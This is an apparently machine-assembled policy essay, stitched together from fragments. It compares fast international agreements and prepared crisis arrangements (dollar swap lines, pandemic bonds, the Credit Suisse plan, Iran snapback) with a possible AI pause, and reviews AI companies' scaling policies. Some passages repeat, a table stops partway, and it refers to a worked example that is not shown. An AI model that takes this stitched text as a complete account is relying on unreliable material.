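The main dispute had been over inspections. The Western governments thought that policing a ban on underground tests required visits to Soviet territory. By early 1963 the Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviets would accept no more than three. The treaty avoided the dispute by leaving out underground tests. Each side could detect the other's explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space with its own instruments, so neither had to admit inspectors. Negotiators of an AI halt could avoid inspections in the same way only for work that outsiders can detect without entering a data centre.

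**The Chernobyl conventions.** The Soviet Union acknowledged the Chernobyl accident two days after it happened, after Swedish monitors had detected the fallout. Experts met in Vienna for less than four weeks that summer to draft two conventions, and the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted both in September. One requires states to report accidents that could spread dangerous radiation across borders, and the other sets rules for requesting and giving help. The drafters could work from voluntary guidelines that the agency had published on both subjects before the accident.

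Each convention needed only three states to take effect, so the duty to notify became binding a month after adoption. The notification convention also left each government to judge whether a release was serious enough to report. A convention on the safety of the reactors themselves was not adopted until 1994.

In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. American and Russian negotiators met in Geneva on 12 September and announced a framework for eliminating Syria's chemical weapons two days later. On 27 September the United Nations Security Council made it binding, and inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October.

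The United States and Russia could agree quickly in 2013 on eliminating Syria's chemical weapons because the Chemical Weapons Convention already defined what Syria had to give up, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons already employed people who knew how to check. American engineers had also built a transportable machine for neutralising such chemicals earlier that year. The convention had taken more than four years to enter into force after it was signed. The two governments were also deciding what a third, much weaker party would surrender, which is easier than agreeing on what to give up themselves.

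Syria shipped out the last of its declared stockpile within about ten months of the attack. But the declaration was incomplete, and international investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin again in 2017. A hurried AI halt would have the same weakness if it relied on each developer's own list of its training runs.

The World Health Organization's members did not decide to negotiate a pandemic agreement until December 2021, almost two years into the COVID-19 emergency. They adopted the main text in May 2025 without an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and treatments developed from them. Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until members finish the annex, according to a May 2026 WHO statement, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, reprinted by Africa Global Village.

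The dispute is over who benefits from shared pathogen data. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. Developing countries would then hand over their data with no guarantee of receiving the resulting vaccines. Another round in September ended without consensus. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that a few delegations said there was no reason to rush, given the stakes. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target, more than seven years after the emergency began.

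As Wilkinson and colleagues suggest, WHO's members agreed on a text by postponing the hardest question, but 18 months later the rest of the agreement still could not enter into force because that question was unresolved. A standby agreement on AI that left verification to an annex might likewise not be in force when the opportunity to use it came.

### Earlier work behind the fast agreements

During the ten days in Moscow and the three days in Geneva, governments bargained under pressure, but they were finishing or applying work that had taken years. The speed of these agreements is therefore partly evidence for the value of preparation, not just for governments' ability to improvise.

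But preparation alone had not been enough. The test-ban talks had gone on for years before the Cuban missile crisis, and the IAEA's guidelines stayed voluntary until the Chernobyl reactor exploded. This pattern fits the view that parties should draft agreements early and expect to sign them when a crisis comes. However, the agreements reached quickly had both early preparation and pressure from a crisis, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

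The COVID-19 talks come closest to combining great pressure with little groundwork on the disputed point, since the 2011 scheme covered only influenza. Countries reached no agreement during the emergency. That comparison is weak too, because almost every country took part in the pandemic talks, while three parties negotiated the test ban and two negotiated the Syrian framework.

The agreements that were negotiated quickly also required little of their parties. The hotline agreement did not require either side to use the line, and the test ban let both superpowers continue testing underground. A duty to report AI incidents belongs in this group, whereas a coordinated pause with inspections resembles the provisions that negotiators left out.

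Another limitation is that only one of the agreements in the table, the Syrian framework, took effect quickly enough to deal with the crisis that prompted it. The hotline was set up after the missile crisis, and the notification convention came five months after the Chernobyl accident, too late to help people living nearby. Both were in place for the next emergency.

### The negotiations that failed

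Most of these studies count only negotiations that produced an agreement. Konken (2021), in *Choosing not to conclude*, also reconstructed failed negotiations from press releases, archived web pages and leaked cables. Between 1980 and 2020, 46 percent of the preferential trade negotiations that Canada and the United States began produced no agreement. These failed negotiations lasted at least 1,942 months in total, or roughly five years each, while the median time to negotiate an agreement was 18 months.

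Leaving out failed attempts makes negotiation look faster than it is. If 46 percent of attempts fail and 54 percent succeed, half of all attempts will have succeeded only once about 93 percent of the eventual successes are complete. An even chance of a deal therefore requires waiting almost as long as the slowest successful negotiations took.

Negotiations might fail less often in a real AI emergency. Konken finds that failures became common after the mid-2000s, when countries already had so many trade agreements that they could tolerate not reaching a new one. Changes of leader also mattered. Neither explanation would apply to a six-week negotiation in which the parties feared what would happen without an agreement. However, companies that doubted the danger would still find having no agreement tolerable.

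Some quickly negotiated agreements are a sign that earlier talks failed. Konken and Lee (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Failed Economic*, report that 31 percent of American attempts to negotiate investment treaties failed. The United States signed 54 framework agreements, typically three to five pages long, where talks on investment or trade treaties had broken down. A dataset that counted these as agreements would record fast successes even though the parties had set aside what they originally wanted.

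### Windows of weeks, months and a year

The Syrian framework is the only agreement in the table that was in operation within six weeks of the event that prompted it. Governments also finished the text of the test ban in that time by dropping the disputed part, but giving it legal force took another 11 weeks. To have advantages equivalent to Syria's, the three companies would need an accepted definition of the dangerous capability, a testing institute that already had access to their models, and somebody able to threaten them with something worse than a halt.

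Five or six months can be enough time to agree on rules for reporting and mutual help, provided that experts have already worked on them. Governments agreed on the text of the Chernobyl conventions within that time, and the duty to notify became legally binding six months and a day after the accident. The hotline took more than six months, although it was technically simple and both governments wanted it.

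Every agreement in the table except the pandemic agreement was in operation within a year, even if the test ban is timed from the missile crisis. None of those agreements needed a new inspectorate, and one that did would probably take longer. An agreement that divides large gains among many countries would probably also take more than a year, judging by the pandemic annex and the typical trade negotiation.

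These durations can replace the six-week median assumed in the worked comparison, although treating a single case as a median is crude. If the median negotiation takes 24 days, as the Syrian framework did, bargaining in a six-week window is worth 0.42V, about the same as the 0.40V from a prepared commitment that always holds. Bargaining is worth 0.09V if the median is 153 days, as with the Chernobyl texts, and 0.03V if it is 18 months. Negotiating on the spot is therefore worth about as much as a prepared commitment only at the Syrian speed, which depended on an existing treaty and inspectorate.

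## How prepared arrangements performed in past crises

Slow negotiations are a reason to prepare only if prepared arrangements work when a crisis comes. The worked comparison assumed that a commitment fits the crisis 60 percent of the time and, in its less favourable version, holds half the time. Central banks, governments and the World Bank have tested several such arrangements since 2008. People remember these cases partly because they went unusually well or badly, and there are too few of them to check the assumed percentages. The cases are more useful for finding out where prepared arrangements break down.

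| Arrangement | Agreed beforehand | Trigger | Speed | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar swap lines, March 2020 | Standing credit lines among six central banks | A central bank's request, which the lender may refuse | Easier terms about two weeks after the first strain | Good for banks, poor for other borrowers |
| Chiang Mai Initiative, autumn 2008 | Credit lines among Asian governments | A member's request, mostly tied to an IMF programme | Not used | Poor |
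| Pandemic bonds, Ebola, 2018–20 | Insurance for poor countries | Deaths in two countries | No payment | Poor |
| Pandemic bonds, COVID-19 | The same insurance | Deaths, a 12-week wait and rising cases | 78 days after WHO declared an emergency | Partial |
| Credit Suisse, March 2023 | A plan to turn the bank's bonds into shares | A decision by the Swiss supervisor | Ready in five days, not used | Disputed |
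| UN sanctions on Iran, 2025 | Sanctions that return unless the Security Council votes otherwise | A complaint by one party to the nuclear deal | 30 days | Partial |
| US Budget Control Act, 2011 | Automatic spending cuts | A committee's failure to agree | 15 months after the committee gave up | Poor |

### Two networks of credit lines

Many banks outside the United States borrow and lend in dollars. If their lenders pull back, their central bank can do little because it cannot create dollars. Under a swap line, the Federal Reserve gives a foreign central bank dollars for an equal value of its currency, and the two later reverse the exchange at the same rate. The foreign central bank lends the dollars to banks in its own country and bears the loss if a bank defaults.

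The Federal Reserve improvised the modern swap lines in late 2007, beginning with the central banks of the euro area and Switzerland. Choi, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Fed's Central Bank Swap Lines and FIMA Repo Facility*, trace them to a 1960s instrument used mainly to fund intervention in currency markets. During 2008 the network grew to 14 foreign central banks, and their borrowing peaked at $598 billion. The lines lapsed in early 2010, but according to Yale New Bagehot's *Swap Lines*, the European debt crisis forced central banks to restore them three months later. In October 2013 the Federal Reserve and five other central banks made their lines permanent.

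The contracts and procedures were already in place when the pandemic frightened investors in March 2020. Dollars had been getting harder to borrow since the end of February. On Sunday 15 March, the six central banks cut the price of their dollar swap lines by a quarter of a percentage point and added longer loans, as the European Central Bank's *Coordinated central bank action* (2020) announced. Four days later, the Federal Reserve opened temporary lines to nine more central banks, all of which had had one in 2008. The next day, the original six moved from weekly to daily auctions.

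The Federal Reserve kept the right to approve or deny each request for dollars (Federal Reserve, 2020), so the swap lines resembled a standby agreement in which one lender made the final decision.

The lines did not reach everyone who needed dollars. Central banks without a line raised money by selling American government bonds, which added to the turmoil in that market. Foreign official holdings of the bonds fell by nearly $150 billion in March. On 31 March the Federal Reserve announced a facility that would lend these central banks dollars against their bonds. Insurers and ordinary companies could not borrow through the lines, and banks seem to have built up their own reserves before lending the dollars to others.

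Choi and colleagues report that currencies with access to the dollar swap lines were under significantly less strain than others. They work for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, so they are judging their own institution's policy. They also concede that several rescue measures ran at the same time and their effects are hard to separate. Strains eased more when the dollars arrived than when central banks announced them. An AI agreement might work similarly. A joint statement by three companies would probably reassure people less than an auditor's first report from inside a data centre.

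After the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, the countries of Southeast Asia agreed with China, Japan and South Korea on the Chiang Mai Initiative, a network of currency swap agreements worth roughly $80 billion on paper by 2008. A member could draw only a fifth of its allowance freely. To draw the rest, it needed a programme with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), even though resentment of the IMF's conditions in 1997 was one of the reasons for creating the initiative.

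When South Korea ran short of dollars in autumn 2008, it did not use the Chiang Mai Initiative, a network of currency swap agreements among East Asian countries. It took a $30 billion swap line from the Federal Reserve instead, as did Singapore. The initiative's members later pooled and enlarged their fund and let countries borrow a larger share without an IMF program, but in March 2020 South Korea and Singapore turned to the Federal Reserve again.

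The two networks were much alike on paper, but the Federal Reserve could create as many dollars as borrowers needed. It also had a selfish reason to lend, since a dollar shortage abroad disrupts American markets. The Asian lenders would have had to give up reserves that they might soon need themselves.

A government that drew on the Chiang Mai Initiative would also have publicly revealed that it needed rescuing. Similarly, under the pausing scheme that Alaga and Schuett propose, a developer that reports a failed model test reveals its problem to customers and investors before they hear anything about its rivals' models.

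### Insurance that waited for deaths

Unlike the swap lines, which depended on officials' judgment, the World Bank's pandemic bonds released money according to a formula. The bank sold $320 million of these bonds in 2017, along with $105 million of similar contracts, after money had arrived too slowly during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Germany and Japan paid most of the high interest that investors received. If an outbreak met the formula's conditions, investors would lose some or all of their money, and the World Bank would pass it to poor countries.

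For Ebola, the formula required at least 250 deaths, with at least 20 in a second country. The outbreak that began in eastern Congo in August 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, but only a handful of them died in Uganda, so the bonds paid nothing. The same programme had a smaller cash fund that officials could release at their discretion, and they used it to send about $60 million to fight Ebola in Congo.

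COVID-19 met the requirement for deaths fairly early, but the formula also required that 12 weeks pass from the start of the outbreak and that cases be rising in poor countries. The firm that did the calculations confirmed on 17 April 2020 that the outbreak qualified, 78 days after WHO declared an international emergency and five weeks after it began calling the disease a pandemic. The payment was $196 million for 64 countries, or about $3 million each.

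The formula was this strict because investors cannot easily price a risk that depends on an official's opinion, and they ask for more interest if small outbreaks can cost them money. Each extra condition made the insurance cheaper by making a payment less likely. But the money was supposed to help stop outbreaks early, and early action has usually failed by the time an outbreak has killed people in two countries.

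AI developers who negotiate a trigger are in the same position as the investors, because each extra condition makes it less likely that they will have to act on their promise. Suppose the three companies in the running example had promised to halt after confirmed damage in two countries. Anyone could check that condition, but it would not be met during a six-week window in which nobody has yet been hurt. A test score could trigger the halt much earlier, but it would lead to disputes about the test. The World Bank's discretionary cash suggests a compromise in which a named official can start a short halt on early evidence, while a long halt requires a stricter condition.

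### The plan for Credit Suisse

In March 2023 the Swiss authorities had a detailed plan for the failure of Credit Suisse, one of the world's most important banks, but chose not to use it. After 2008, governments had agreed that shareholders and bondholders should pay for such failures. The usual method is a *bail-in*, in which the supervisor wipes out the shareholders and turns the bank's bonds into new shares. This makes the bondholders the bank's owners and gives it new capital without taxpayers' money.

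The trigger was a judgment by the Swiss supervisor, FINMA, that Credit Suisse could no longer survive. FINMA had worked on the case with American and British authorities since the summer of 2022. According to the Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024), customers withdrew more than 100 billion francs in deposits that October. FINMA began to draft its restructuring order in mid-October and rehearsed valuing the bank in November.

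On 15 March 2023 the bank's largest shareholder ruled out investing more, and large withdrawals resumed. The authorities gave themselves until Sunday evening, before Asian markets opened.

The Swiss regulator FINMA had a plan ready for Credit Suisse in March 2023. *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), a review by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reports that FINMA had cut the time it needed to prepare from seven to ten days to five. Foreign authorities received near-final documents on Saturday morning. Under the plan, FINMA would have converted more than 50 billion francs of bonds into shares and replaced the management. The bank would have reopened on Monday with core capital of about 44 percent of its risk-weighted assets, which is very high for any bank.

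Instead, the government announced on Sunday that UBS, the other big Swiss bank, would buy Credit Suisse for three billion francs in shares. Emergency decrees took away the right of both banks' shareholders to vote on the deal and created new liquidity lines of up to 200 billion francs. The government also promised to cover up to nine billion francs of losses on certain assets once UBS had borne the first five billion. FINMA had Credit Suisse write off about 16 billion francs of its riskiest bonds.

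The plan may not have suited the crisis. It would have given the bank capital, but the bank's immediate problem was that customers no longer trusted it. Customers kept leaving even after the authorities confirmed on 15 March that Credit Suisse met its capital requirements. In *Government handling of the CS crisis* (2024), the Swiss Federal Council doubts that a restructuring would have restored trust as effectively as the takeover did. The authorities also feared that heavy losses for bondholders would spread panic, since several American banks had failed that month.

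The plan also had practical gaps. It needed a *public liquidity backstop*, a state-guaranteed source of cash for a bank in restructuring. The Financial Stability Board had recommended one in 2016, but Switzerland still had no law for it. American investors held many of the bonds, and under American law converting them into shares counted as a sale of securities. The American regulator does not confirm in advance that such a sale is exempt from registration, so Credit Suisse would have had to rely on its own lawyers. Because of the bank's size, nobody had planned to sell it whole as part of a restructuring. The parliamentary committee found that Swiss emergency planning concentrated too much on Switzerland, according to its closing assessment as quoted by niepelt.ch.

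The other reading is that the plan strengthened the state's bargaining position. The Financial Stability Board concludes that it was an "executable alternative", and foreign authorities confirmed that they would have supported it. FINMA said it would have carried out the plan on Sunday if the merger talks had failed. In the Swiss Times' *Bern business law professor ruffles PUK report on CS*, law professor Peter V. Kunz says the inquiry revealed at least three ready-made solutions, although officials had claimed at the time that there was no alternative to the takeover.

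A fallback plan can get the state a better deal in such talks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a merger saves 20 billion francs compared with a chaotic collapse, and the state and the buyer split equally whatever they gain over their fallbacks. Without a plan, the state gets 10 billion. If the plan alone would save the state eight billion, the state gets that eight billion plus half of the remaining 12 billion, or 14 billion in total. But if the buyer sees only an even chance that the state would use the plan, the plan counts for only four billion, and the state gets 12 billion.

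UBS had some reason for such doubts. BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023) reports that the finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, was unwilling to let Switzerland be the first country to close a global bank. She said this after the event, but UBS may well have guessed it. The authorities refused some of UBS's conditions and accepted others only in part, yet UBS still obtained the loss guarantee. It is therefore unclear how much the plan improved the terms.

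The evidence that preparation saved time is stronger. Officials first sounded out UBS in October 2022. In November, government lawyers confirmed that the cabinet could create a liquidity backstop under emergency powers, and at the end of December FINMA told Credit Suisse to list potential buyers and open its records to them. An emergency ordinance creating the backstop took effect on the evening of 16 March, one day after UBS handed over its conditions. The merger used much of what the authorities had prepared for other scenarios.

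All of these evaluators have an interest in the conclusion. The Financial Stability Board was reviewing rules it had written, and the Federal Council was defending its own decision. Their accounts are also hard to reconcile on one point. The Federal Council assumes that without the solution found on Sunday, Credit Suisse would have become insolvent as soon as the Asian markets opened, while FINMA insisted that it would have restructured the bank first.

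In October 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court ruled that FINMA had lacked a sufficient legal basis for the bond write-off, one of the improvised parts of the deal. FINMA said it would appeal.

Credit Suisse's fear of looking weak also delayed the use of help, as similar fears had in Asia. Between October and December 2022 the bank decided three times against drawing emergency loans, partly because it would have had to disclose them. In November the authorities put off the liquidity backstop, partly because the bank worried about public reaction. A government that prepares emergency measures for AI companies should expect the same resistance, and should avoid rules that let a company decide when its own emergency has begun.

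### Defaults meant to force a deal

Some prepared arrangements leave the terms to later talks and fix only what happens if the talks fail. The best-known example is the mechanism in the Iran nuclear deal that diplomats called *snapback*. In 2015 the United Nations Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions on Iran, but Western governments worried that Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore them. Under the resolution, if any party to the deal complained of serious non-compliance, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto a resolution to keep them lifted.

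France, Germany and Britain filed a complaint on 28 August 2025. They offered to delay the return of UN sanctions for up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 9 September Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency agreed in Cairo on a framework for inspections, but the Europeans did not consider it enough. On 19 September the UN Security Council voted down a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, and on 26 September it voted down a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay. Both received four votes in favour and nine against. The sanctions returned on schedule the following evening.

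It mattered who invoked the clause. The United States had tried to use it in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Nearly all the other Council members held that it had lost the right to do so, and the attempt failed. The Europeans' right would have expired on 18 October 2025, which helps explain their timing.

Snapback took effect on schedule, but its drafters had designed it for a different situation, in which Iran broke a working agreement. By August 2025 the United States had long since left the agreement, Iran had gone far beyond the limits on enrichment, and Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites that June. The Europeans now wanted access for inspectors above all. Once the sanctions returned, Iran's foreign minister said that the Cairo framework for inspections no longer applied. Russia and China did not recognise the sanctions, which therefore took legal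 effect without the cooperation of two of the governments whose trade with Iran mattered most.

The US Congress had similarly tried to force itself to compromise in 2011. The Budget Control Act gave a committee of six Republicans and six Democrats until 23 November to agree on how to reduce the deficit. Unless Congress adopted at least $1.2 trillion of savings over ten years, automatic cuts, meant to be unacceptable to both parties, would make up the difference. Half would fall on defence, which Republicans wanted to protect, and half on other programmes, many of which Democrats wanted to protect.

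The committee gave up on 21 November. Congress postponed the cuts by two months at the last moment, and they began on 1 March 2013.

A default forces a deal only if each side dislikes it more than the terms the other side is offering. Many Republicans disliked cuts to defence, but less than they disliked higher taxes. Many Democrats preferred the automatic cuts to a deal that cut pensions and health benefits without raising taxes. The automatic cuts were also more than a year away when the committee met, so both parties could hope to change them later. They were partly right, since Congress raised the spending limits several times from 2013 onwards.

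The same problem appears in Fearon's model, where bargainers hold out longer when the rival deals are far apart and they lose little by having no deal. A law that froze disputed AI work from the tenth day of a crisis would hurt sooner than the budget cuts did, but it would not hurt everyone equally. The leading company would lose sales every week, while a company far behind might be content with the freeze and have no reason to make concessions.

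The drafters of such a law should therefore assume that the freeze will happen. Few members of Congress defended the automatic cuts as good policy, because they were designed to be bad enough that Congress would avoid them. A freeze on the dangerous work would at least protect the public while the companies argued.

### Chatham House's four conditions

In their Chatham House paper, Wilkinson and colleagues draw lessons from three other crises. During the financial crisis of 2007–08, central banks and finance ministries coordinated emergency lending, and stricter rules for banks followed. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which locked people's files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It hit over a third of the trusts in Britain's National Health Service. A security researcher stopped it that evening by buying a web domain, and the British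 government later centralised its response to cyberattacks. In the third crisis, COVID-19, governments mostly improvised on their own.

Wilkinson and colleagues think the response to the 2008 financial crisis succeeded because four conditions held: the crisis hurt all the major powers, capable institutions already existed, experts understood what was happening, and a few bodies had the authority to act. WannaCry met enough of these conditions within Britain, but no international body had jurisdiction, so little changed internationally. COVID-19 largely failed to meet them, because its origin was disputed, expertise had become politicised, and WHO had no enforcement powers.

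Success in these three cases is measured mainly by lasting reform, not by whether the harm was stopped in time. The new bank rules came after the worst of the financial crisis. WannaCry ended because one person found a flaw, before any institution had much chance to act. Three cases are also too few to separate the effects of four conditions. If the success met all four and the failure met hardly any, nobody can tell which ones mattered.

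The prepared arrangements support the condition about existing institutions, with one large exception. The swap lines and the Swiss preparations worked quickly because people already had the contracts, data and contacts. The exception is the Chiang Mai Initiative, which also existed in 2008 but whose members sought help elsewhere.

A telephone line can go unused in the same way. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina, and the Pentagon immediately requested a secure call between the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. The two ministries had shared a direct line since 2008. China declined the call, and its defence ministry said a few days later that the United States had not created the right atmosphere. China had already cut back military contacts in August 2022, after the American politician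 Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. China refused to talk to show its displeasure, and either government could refuse calls on the new channel for AI incidents for the same reason. They could make that less likely by holding routine calls between technical staff, so that answering did not count as a concession.

Equal harm looks less important than Wilkinson and colleagues suggest, at least for existing arrangements. The dollar shortage of 2020 hurt some countries much more than others, and only the United States could supply dollars. The Federal Reserve lent them because doing so also served American interests. Snapback was aimed at a single country and needed nobody's consent once the Europeans had complained. Equal harm probably matters more for new agreements, where every party must agree.

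Clear facts are useful but can come too late. The pandemic bonds defined an emergency extremely clearly, but by the time an outbreak met the definition, the best time to use the money had passed. In the Credit Suisse case, the Swiss central bank and finance ministry feared that a bail-in might set off a global crisis, while most of the foreign authorities and private institutions that a Swiss expert group consulted considered that risk much smaller. The Swiss acted within days despite this disagreement over a central fact, because they did not need the others to agree.

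Past crises give the most support to concentrated authority. The Federal Reserve and the Swiss government could each decide over a weekend, while a congressional committee with six members from each party failed to reach a decision in nearly four months. However, Wilkinson and colleagues say that emergency powers bypassed the usual vetoes in 2008, but the American government had to ask Congress for its main bank rescue. The House of Representatives voted the plan down on 29 September 2008 and passed a revised version only on 3 October, after share prices had plunged. A government that waits for a crisis before asking for emergency powers may lose days getting them, or may be refused.

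### What decided the outcomes, and how far AI is similar

The trigger determined how the pandemic bonds performed. Its formula was objective and nobody could manipulate it, but it measured the harm that the money was meant to prevent. Snapback's trigger suited its purpose much better, since one party could start the process and nobody could block it. However, a party could also use it in bad faith or over an unrelated dispute.

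*Authority* explains most of what happened at Credit Suisse, where one government could override shareholders and change the law by decree. It also explains why the American attempt at snapback failed in 2020 and the European one succeeded in 2025 under the same text. The common-auditor scheme for AI companies would need to make clear who may declare a halt, and what happens if a company has left the scheme or says that the auditor has exceeded its powers.

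Unlike the Chiang Mai Initiative, the swap lines had money in place. A pause in AI work would mostly need people and access in place instead. An auditor with staff already in the data centres can begin on the first day, while one with only a signed contract must first recruit staff and negotiate their entry.

*Room to adapt* may be the hardest of these to combine with a firm promise. Within a week the Federal Reserve changed the price, length and frequency of its loans and added nine borrowers, and at the end of the month it announced a new facility. It could do this because each change gave borrowers more. The World Bank could not loosen the formula of its bonds because any change would have taken money from investors. Most changes to an AI pause would also leave some party worse off, so the parties would do well to agree beforehand on a person or body that may adjust the terms within fixed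 limits, for example by extending a 30-day halt to 60 days.

The two cases where preparation helped most were financial, and they are a weaker guide to AI than their speed suggests. Those arrangements offered help to institutions in trouble, whereas a pause takes something away from companies that are doing well. A bank running out of cash has to accept the state's terms by Sunday night, but a frontier developer with the best model in the world can argue because it has customers and money.

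The Credit Suisse case is still the closest match for a government dealing with a developer subject to its own laws. The trouble began inside one company, officials had days to act, and foreign regulators had to agree. But bank supervisors knew far more than AI regulators usually do. The Swiss central bank had monitored Credit Suisse's liquidity daily since June 2022, and FINMA could obtain new accounts within five days. A government that wanted a similar fallback for AI would need the legal order, the technical staff and regular access to unreleased models well before a test produced alarming results.

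Snapback is the most useful of these designs for the United States and China, but the circumstances in which it was adopted are the least like theirs. Iran accepted it in 2015 because it received sanctions relief in return and was the weakest party in the negotiations. Neither the United States nor China would accept a clause that applied only to itself, but they might accept a mutual one attached to something both wanted to keep. For instance, if the United States relaxed its export controls on chips in exchange for inspections, the controls could return 30 days after an unresolved complaint, and China could stop admitting inspectors on the same day. Each would then lose something if the talks failed, though the events of 2011 suggest that this might not be enough to produce a deal.

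## What AI companies did with their own advance commitments

Central banks or governments backed the arrangements that worked in past financial crises. Since 2023, AI developers have made conditional commitments backed by little except their own word. Several of these commitments came due in 2025 and 2026.

### What the companies promised

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three follow the if-then pattern, tying protections to levels of dangerous capability. Each company decides for itself when one of its models has reached a level.

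Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. It required safeguards called ASL-3 for any model that could help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. These safeguards combined filters on dangerous questions and answers with tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic left the safeguards for more capable models largely undefined.

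OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. Under the April 2025 version, a High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or attack well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. That is close to the capability in the running example. Google DeepMind ties its security measures and release conditions to "critical capability levels."

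All three companies gave themselves a way out if a rival did not match them. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protections. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm the change in risk and announce the adjustment. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. These escape clauses lack the penalty that Rosendorff and Milner thought necessary. In the running example, one rival that kept training could release the leader from its promise, and the leader would judge whether that rival's safeguards were worse.

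OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but gives as a typical condition a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI has never announced that a rival has met this condition. OpenAI alone would decide whether a competitor was safety-conscious enough, so the promise is hard for it to break and for anyone else to invoke.

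### How well they kept earlier promises

In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as outside testing and the security of model weights. Nine more joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 against a detailed rubric, using only what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over half. For the security of model weights the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that guarded its weights well but disclosed nothing about it would also score zero, so the scores measure public evidence of compliance more than compliance itself. However, rivals deciding whether to rely on a promise have only that evidence to use.

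At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded the 12 frameworks then published on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ran from 8 to 35 percent. They cover only what the companies wrote, so a company with a poor framework might still follow it faithfully.

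Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy comes closer to a test of conduct. Anthropic (2026) lists four lapses in its log of policy changes. The company finished one round of evaluations three days late, changed some tests of autonomy without updating the policy, left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and in one field did not design its tests to establish the required safety margin. It judged the risk minimal in every case. The lapses were minor and Anthropic disclosed them voluntarily, but on two points it then changed the rule rather than its practice. It extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, and it dropped the fixed margin because nobody knew how to measure it with confidence.

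The most important trigger in the early policy did work. In May 2025 Anthropic put the ASL-3 protections in place for the models concerned as a precaution, because it could not tell for certain whether they had crossed the threshold. But in the same month it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from many users reaching an unguarded model, and very little of it from the few employees able to steal one. That may well be right, but other companies can put only limited trust in a commitment that its author can narrow in the month it falls due.

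### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to hold back models until adequate safeguards existed. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and declines to commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments, and reports on its models' risks every three to six months.

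The timing is awkward for Anthropic because two weeks earlier it had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, models had approached thresholds without clearly passing them, which left a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. In biology, models passed most of the quick tests, but a longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Second, governments had moved slowly and shifted their focus to competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to provide some protections for very capable models. RAND had written that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not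 possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

Anthropic also argues more generally that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public. The company could have kept the old structure by defining the later protections loosely enough to meet easily, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

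Ambiguity about the thresholds was the weaker reason. It undercut Anthropic's case for asking others to act, but it had not stopped the company from applying ASL-3 to itself. The stronger reason was that a single company could not meet the later requirements. But the old policy required Anthropic to stop in that case. Anthropic changed its mind about whether stopping alone would help, and it did so before reaching the levels at which it might have had to stop. Kydland and Prescott's problem of time inconsistency usually appears when the time comes to keep a promise. Here the company foresaw what keeping its promise would require it to give up, and revised the promise in advance. That is more honest than breaking the promise, but it gives rivals no more reason to rely on such commitments.

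Three conditional commitments remain in an appendix to the July revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Two concern models that Anthropic calls "highly capable" and can require delay. The third applies when any competitor has better protection, regardless of the model.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
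| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall level of protection, delaying as needed |
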